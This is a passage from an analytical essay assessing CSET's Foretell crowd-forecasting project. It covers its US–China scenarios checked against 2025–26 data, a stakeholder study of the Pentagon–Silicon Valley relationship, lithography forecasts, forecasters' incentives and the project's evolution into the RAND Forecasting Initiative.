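Rising tensions nearly rule out Virtually Integrated but leave the odds between the other two scenarios even, because a sharp rise is equally likely in both (90 ÷ 90 = 1). The size of the rise makes no difference to those odds as long as it is equally likely in both. Commercial investment is four times as likely to rise in Tense Balance as in Domestic & Securitized, so a rise moves the odds between them to four to one in favor of Tense Balance.

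Six of the 11 metrics in CSET's table measure tensions or defence investment, so they do little to separate the two leading scenarios. The three that measure commercial investment do separate them. The diagnostic value of the other two, skilled migration and remote work, is unknown because nobody estimated how likely they were to rise or fall in Tense Balance.

Trend departure is poorly suited to the metrics that matter most here. If an industry is already growing fast and continues at the same pace, the departure is zero, even though a continued boom is what Tense Balance describes. According to the companies' annual reports, the combined revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft roughly doubled between 2014 and 2019, from about $440 billion to about $900 billion, and doubled again to about $1.8 trillion by 2024. CSET's model extends a straight line, so a series that keeps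 doubling will eventually rise above it, but not by much over the 18 months that the crowd forecasts. Taken alone, a zero on this metric would have been good evidence against Domestic & Securitized, in which the industry declines. When CSET averages the metrics, a zero only pulls the average toward zero.

The three scenarios also leave out some possible futures. In the invented example, suppose that tensions and commercial investment both fall. CSET omitted this fourth combination, so the calculation divides 100 percent among the other three and gives Virtually Integrated 62 percent, even though investment has fallen. Sempere had a similar worry that scenario planning in general may offer no way to notice when all of one's hypotheses are bad. An "other" category with its own probability would at least allow for this, although it is hard to estimate how likely any observation would be in a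 scenario nobody has described.

### The scenarios against 2025 and 2026

The clearest result is the AI boom. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI at $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, of which $285.9 billion went to American companies. The evidence on US–China tensions is much more mixed.

| Indicator | Before or early in the pandemic | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
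| US–China goods trade | $560 billion (2019) | $415 billion | First-half imports from China down 23% on a year earlier, exports down 1% |
| Unfavourable views of China, Pew panel | 79% (March 2020) | 77% | 71% |
| Japanese scrambles against Chinese aircraft, fiscal years from April | 675 (2019) | 366 | 139 in April–June, up from 122 a year earlier |
| Private AI investment, worldwide | $58 billion (2019) | $345 billion | |

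The trade figures in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Trade Relations* (2026) fit the scenarios with high tensions, but public opinion and fighter scrambles moved the other way. Scrambles fell to 366, about half their 2021 level (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Annual Report on JASDF fighters scramble*, 2026), although they rose again in the spring of 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Quarterly report on JASDF fighters scramble*, 2026). Yet in the year with 366 scrambles, a Chinese coast guard helicopter entered Japanese airspace near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier repeatedly aimed their radar at Japanese jets. An index that averaged trade, public opinion and scrambles might well have shown little change in tensions during a year of tariffs and retaliatory export controls.

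US–China diplomacy had softened by 2026. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) described a trade truce and a planned presidential visit to China. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration's November 2025 national security strategy did not name China as a competitor. In May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up boards to identify tariffs they could lift.

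Tense Balance nevertheless came closest to what happened. The AI industry boomed, trade with China shrank, and commercial and security interests conflicted over exports of advanced chips. The administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds, and members of Congress responded with bills to restrict such sales. But in the scenario, industry pushes for trade and the government limits it for security reasons, whereas here the administration relaxed a security restriction. Former officials accused it of trading national security for commercial concessions.

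The scenario also gives the wrong cause for the boom. Aiken and Page expected it to come from demand for health screening, driverless cars and factory robots. Nearly half of all private AI investment in 2025 went to generative AI, which none of the three scenarios mentions.

Some of the separation between the two economies described in Domestic & Securitized did occur. According to the Congressional Research Service, American private equity investment in China fell from $140 billion in 2019 to less than $1 billion five years later. But the separation was far from complete, since China was still America's fourth-largest partner in goods trade in 2025. Private money for AI did not dry up either. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, a small fraction of the private total for 2025 alone.

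The boom described in Virtually Integrated happened, and the scenario somewhat resembles the diplomacy of 2026. But its central claim was that both countries' interest in free trade would overcome the tensions, and trade fell by more than a quarter in 2025. Even a lasting rise in remote software jobs would not outweigh that decline. The share of postings that allow remote work can also rise while jobs disappear, and employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from 2024.

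The indicators did not move steadily toward this outcome. In 2023, only two years before the scenarios' date of 2025, unfavourable views of China peaked at 83 percent, and private AI investment worldwide was $104 billion, down from $145 billion in 2021. On those two metrics, Domestic & Securitized looked like the most likely scenario. Trade was still about $582 billion in 2024, slightly above its pre-pandemic level. It fell well below that level only in 2025, and no forecast that CSET collected in 2020 extended nearly that far.

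Page and colleagues had named Tense Balance as one of the two most likely scenarios and had leaned slightly toward it. This is only weak evidence that the method works. A perfect method would always include the right scenario in its top two, and picking two of the three at random would include it two times in three, so the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds that the method works, is at most 1.5. Treating the slight lean as a definite choice raises the limit to 3. The success also does not show that the crowd was needed. In 2020 relations with China were already deteriorating and the big tech companies were already growing, so anyone who assumed that both trends would continue would also have chosen Tense Balance. A proper test would need many sets of scenarios, with a probability on each scenario that could be graded with a Brier score, but CSET had one set and gave no probabilities.

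## Using the forecasts to settle expert disagreement and guide policy

Page and colleagues expected crowd forecasts to help policymakers in two ways. First, analysts could use them to trace a policy disagreement to a measurable question, such as how much an export control would cost American chipmakers, which would make the disagreement more manageable. Second, the forecasts could warn of change. Two officials might disagree about whether the world is heading toward the Domestic & Securitized scenario but agree on what to do if it is. By watching dozens of forecasts, they could see when to reconsider their strategy.

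In December 2020 CSET applied the method to a narrower subject, the chip trade between China and the rest of the world. Saif Khan, a CSET researcher who studied semiconductor supply chains, worked with Page on the four scenarios. The scenarios differ in whether China can get foreign chips and the foreign machines that make chips. With both, China imports chips while building up its own industry. With chips but not the machines, it stays dependent on imports. With the machines but not chips, it spends heavily on its own production and gains capacity, much of it outdated. With neither, the world's chip supply chains split into one for China and one for everyone else.

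This grid avoids two weaknesses of the 2025 example, because CSET kept all four combinations and any two scenarios differ on at least one of the two predictors. But two of the seven metrics are changes in export controls, the same policy the scenarios were meant to inform. A forecast that Washington will tighten its controls can help a company plan, but an official deciding whether to tighten them needs to know what would happen in either case.

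### The Pentagon and Silicon Valley

CSET tested the first use, locating disagreement, more fully the following year. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) examined the future of the relationship between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley. The department had opened a Defense Innovation Unit in 2015 to adopt commercial technology faster. In 2018 Google employees protested their company's work for the military, and by 2021 people who followed the subject disagreed about how deep the rift was and whether it was closing.

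CSET had chosen the predictors for *Future Indices* itself. This time Page effectively let stakeholders in the debate choose them, by interviewing people from the department, the tech industry and universities. They included Jack Shanahan, formerly of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Nicholas Joseph of the AI company Anthropic, and at least two of CSET's own staff. Page asked them to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to explain why.

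Their answers yielded six factors: Chinese military aggression, Chinese technological capability, the strength of the American tech sector, political polarization, distrust of the military and government, and protests in Silicon Valley. Page added two measures of the relationship itself, contracts and the department's access to talent. Nineteen metrics represented these eight items. Seventeen stakeholders forecast the metrics in a survey, and by early November 2021 Foretell had collected more than 2,700 forecasts of them from 382 people.

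Ten of the 17 stakeholders expected the relationship to improve over five years, five expected it to stay the same, and two expected it to get worse. Page called the first group the improve cohort and the other seven the same/worse cohort, and looked for what divided them.

People who disagree about where a relationship is going may have what Page called a forecast disagreement, over the value a metric will take, or a factor disagreement, over how a change in some factor would affect the outcome. Both kinds arose over the tech sector. The improve cohort's forecasts for the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft averaged $2.6 trillion by mid-2024, and the same/worse cohort's averaged $2.3 trillion. This is a forecast disagreement, which anyone can settle in 2024 by adding up the companies' reported revenues.

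The stakeholders also disagreed about how a stronger tech sector would affect the relationship. Four thought it would improve the relationship, five thought it would worsen it, and eight expected no effect. If revenue turned out to be very high, the four would have reason to become more hopeful and the five less so, so a perfect forecast of revenue would push them further apart. All four belonged to the ten-person improve cohort, so this disagreement is a candidate explanation for the split between the cohorts, though the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.07). If the four had been distributed at random among the 17 stakeholders, all of them would have landed in that cohort about 9 percent of the time.

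The stakeholders mostly agreed about the effect of the other five factors. For example, 82 percent thought that more Chinese military aggression would improve the relationship, and nobody thought it would do harm. *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021) reported that the stakeholders considered this the most important factor. Yet it did not explain the split. The improve cohort gave China a 13 percent chance of seizing a Taiwanese-held feature in the South China Sea within six months, while the same/worse cohort gave it 21 percent. One would expect the reverse if the optimists were counting on Chinese aggression to bring the two sides together. This seems to me the most useful kind of result the method can produce, because a panel discussion might well have spent most of its time on China.

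### The crowd as arbiter

The cohorts' forecasts differed significantly on three metrics, and on all three the crowd was closer to the same/worse cohort.

| Metric | Improve cohort | Same/worse cohort | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with low confidence in the military, 2024 | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| Annual revenue of the five companies, mid-2024 | $2.6 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
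| Annual Defense Department contracts with the five companies, mid-2024 | $1.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Seventeen people is a small sample, and Page made many comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 19 comparisons between groups that do not differ would produce about one significant result by chance. The probability of three or more would be about 7 percent if the comparisons were independent. They were not independent, because someone who is optimistic about tech revenue is probably optimistic about tech contracts too, and this makes several chance results more likely to occur together.

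The result on contracts is the least likely to be due to chance. The stakeholders' forecasts of contracts correlated at 0.7 with their expectations for the relationship, compared with 0.5 for revenue and −0.5 for low confidence in the military. But contracts are one of Page's measures of the relationship, not a cause of its condition. Anyone who expects the relationship to improve will expect more contracts, so this disagreement is close to the original one restated in dollars. That makes it checkable but doesn't explain why the two cohorts disagree.

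The other correlations have a similar problem. Page hoped that stakeholders would revise their overall view after seeing that their forecasts differed from the crowd's, which assumes that the view rests on the forecasts. The forecasts may instead rest on the view, with a general optimism about the Pentagon and Silicon Valley influencing every answer. Showing stakeholders the crowd's forecasts and surveying them again could test this. Page advised them on how to adjust but did not report a second survey, so the study leaves open whether any of them accepted the crowd's forecasts.

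If the crowd is to settle disagreements between experts, it should also be more reliable than they are. CSET's test on 16 metrics compared the crowd with extrapolation, not with experts. This study did compare it with experts, but not quite fairly, because the experts answered once, in the summer, while the crowd could update its forecasts until November. In between, new data showed that annual fundraising by private tech companies had risen 25 percent in a quarter. The crowd's forecast for mid-2024 was $239 billion, far above the two expert cohorts' forecasts of $186 billion and $179 billion, and Page thought the new data had probably influenced it.

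That forecast, like several others, fell outside the range between the two cohorts' forecasts. The crowd put the chance of an employee protest at a big tech company within a year at 25 percent, while the cohorts put it at 38 and 56 percent. It expected the Defense Innovation Unit to turn 19.6 prototypes into large purchases in 2023, while both cohorts expected about 15. In cases like these the crowd offers a third position rather than siding with either cohort, and an expert who knows the Defense Innovation Unit well may reasonably ask what the crowd knows that both cohorts missed.

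### What happened to the forecasts

Both cohorts and the crowd greatly overestimated revenue. The five companies reported a total of about $1.8 trillion for 2024, and the total for the year to mid-2024 was presumably a little lower because revenue was still growing. The crowd's forecast favored the more accurate cohort but was itself at least half a trillion dollars too high. An official who used it to settle the disagreement would have chosen the more accurate cohort but still greatly overestimated the companies' revenue.

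Much of the experts' error probably came from the historical projection. For metrics with past data, they picked one of five bands around the projection, from "much below trend" to "much above trend", and Page converted the average band back into dollars. On revenue, their average choice was the 54th percentile of the projection, so their combined forecast of $2.5 trillion was close to the projection itself, which was made just after the pandemic had increased the companies' sales. The crowd, which gave exact figures, forecast about $200 billion less, which was more accurate but still far too high.

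Looking for disagreement between the crowd and the experts won't reveal a mistake they share. For Japan's scrambles against Chinese aircraft in 2023, the two groups gave nearly the same forecast, 599 from the crowd and 595 from the experts. The crowd also expected the number to rise from year to year, but by fiscal 2025 it had fallen to 366, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. That later figure can't be used to judge the 2023 forecasts, but it does show that the number did not keep rising.

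Page suggested that a written record of forecasts would at least make surprises easier to notice. The example was the jump in tech fundraising, which exceeded what any stakeholder had expected. But the jump was not a reliable guide to the next few years. Private investment in AI, a narrower category, fell between 2021 and 2023 before it boomed.

The five years ended in 2026, but the survey never specified exactly what would count as an improvement in the relationship. It defined a positive change as more exchange of resources such as information, technology and talent, and Page called the definitions "deliberately loose". Compared with the stakeholders, the crowd expected less money in contracts with the big companies but more purchases through the Defense Innovation Unit and more military funding of leading AI research. With such loose definitions, both groups could have claimed to be right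 if all of that had come true.

### A crowd and an expert panel on Chinese lithography

A later project asked a crowd and a group of experts the same questions about lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market, and export controls keep its best machines out of China. In 2024 Foretell's successor, by then called the RAND Forecasting Initiative, asked its crowd whether a Chinese organisation would, before 2026, produce deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines that could process at least 140 wafers an hour. It also asked whether one would, before 2030, produce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, that could process at least 90 an hour. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, planned to compare the crowd's answers with those of RAND analysts and use them in recommendations on American AI policy.

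RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (May 2026) compares crowd forecasters with a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, then revise them after considering one another's reasons. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which summarises think-tank reports, the two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the panel was slightly more accurate.

This is weak evidence for preferring panels. The EUV question stays open until 2030, so there is only one outcome to judge by. In early November 2024 the crowd put the chance of the DUV machine at 25 percent, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. If the answer was no, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.06, and a slightly more sceptical panel that said 15 percent would have scored better, at 0.02.

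The answer was very probably no. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, describes the leading Chinese immersion machine as a prototype in testing, with mass production planned for 2027 at the earliest. It also criticises the RAND initiative's lithography forecasts for being sensitive to wording and lacking detailed reasoning and data. Its own forecast is based on ASML, which took 12 to 14 years to get from demonstration EUV machines to commercial production of advanced chips. China had something like a demonstration machine in 2025, which points to 2037 to 2039. It then lists reasons to move the date, such as espionage, state money and inexperienced suppliers. A policymaker can dispute each step of this reasoning, whereas a bare 25 percent is harder to dispute or learn from, although the crowd's written reasons can partly make up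 for that.

### Forecasters' incentives

Page and colleagues admitted that their method assumes good faith. Forecasters who wanted a particular policy could shade their answers to make it look necessary. They argued that such risks are best handled in concrete cases and do not outweigh the potential benefits. That was a fair answer for a pilot project with little influence, but it gets weaker as the forecasts gain influence and people have more to gain by distorting them. In a simple average of 100 people, ten who agree to say 80 percent instead of 15 raise the result by 6.5 points. Taking the median instead of the average would reduce this effect, as would giving more weight to people with good records.

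Honest competition can distort forecasts too. Forecasters get the best Brier score on average, meaning the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But claiming certainty gives the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. Foretell gave "pro" status to the 50 forecasters who had been most accurate over the previous year, and a prize for finishing near the top makes that gamble more attractive, especially when there are few questions. It also gives people a reason to keep their best arguments to themselves. In 2021, Nuño Sempere and Alex Lawsen analysed such incentive problems on several platforms, including Foretell.

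Scoring forecasters on many questions makes gambling less rewarding, since the losses add up. Forecasters also do not seem to have kept all their reasoning secret. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive lists 183,752 written rationales for 200,901 forecasts, about nine for every ten, though it is hard to know how many contained anything valuable.

The initiative did not score the lithography questions because its stakeholders were interested in a longer time horizon than the scoring allowed. Forecasters therefore could not improve their rankings by working hard on these two questions, which were among those that mattered most to RAND's own analysts.

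### Whether the forecasts changed any decision

The forecaster Eli Lifland has raised the more basic objection that many crowd forecasts would not change anyone's decision, whatever the answer. Lifland cites Page's study as a partial remedy, and it is one because stakeholders supplied the subjects of the questions. But they were not making a decision, and nobody had committed to doing something different if, say, the crowd's forecast for contracts fell below $1.5 billion.

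The stakeholders also named influences that Page could not easily measure, such as AI regulation, the department's culture, and the obstacles facing companies that do not usually sell to it. The Pentagon could change some of these, which makes them more useful to a decision-maker than the polarization of American voters.

Page proposed extending the method with conditional forecasts of what will happen if the government adopts a policy and what will happen if it doesn't. These are much closer to what an official needs, but the difference between the two forecasts is the policy's effect only if the circumstances are otherwise alike. For example, Washington is more likely to tighten export controls if China's chip industry is advancing quickly, so a crowd might correctly forecast more Chinese progress if controls tighten, even if the controls slow that progress. Foretell's *Issue Campaigns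 combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* listed semiconductor trade policy and the American tech workforce as possible subjects for further studies.

According to CSET, Foretell became part of INFER in January 2022. INFER was a larger programme to support US government decisions, run by Cultivate Labs and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. It offered government users early warning of threats, assessment of risks, and help in deciding where to put resources. In February 2024 INFER became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which said it aimed to be the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). RAND repeated that aim in May 2025 (RAND, 2025).

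The initiative has since closed, and its website is now a read-only archive with a notice that gives no reason. Over seven seasons, 3,433 forecasters answered 409 questions, and the programme scored 298 of them. That is a large total for a project that began with about 1,000 registered users, and it leaves researchers a much better record than the 16 metrics CSET had in 2021.

The evidence that the forecasts influenced policy is much weaker than the evidence of forecasting activity. INFER's *Looking back* (2023) called the forecasts "a unique source of information for U.S. Government stakeholders". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* counts 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions that year, and the archive's notice describes the crowd's estimates as informing RAND's research and policy analysis. These statements support the claim that analysts and officials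 received forecasts, but they do not identify a decision that changed because of one. Such a decision may exist, since government users seldom explain publicly what changed their minds, but there is no public evidence of influence comparable to the accuracy results from the ACE tournament.

Others have concluded that research on crowd forecasting should turn from accuracy to use. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Collaborative Intelligence*, addressed to the administration that took office in 2025, noted that IARPA's studies had concentrated on crowds' accuracy. It urged the Director of National Intelligence's office to resume work on crowd forecasting and named the RAND initiative as one of the organisations that could build the next pilot. At RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend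 fitting forecasts into techniques that intelligence analysts already use, such as scenario planning.
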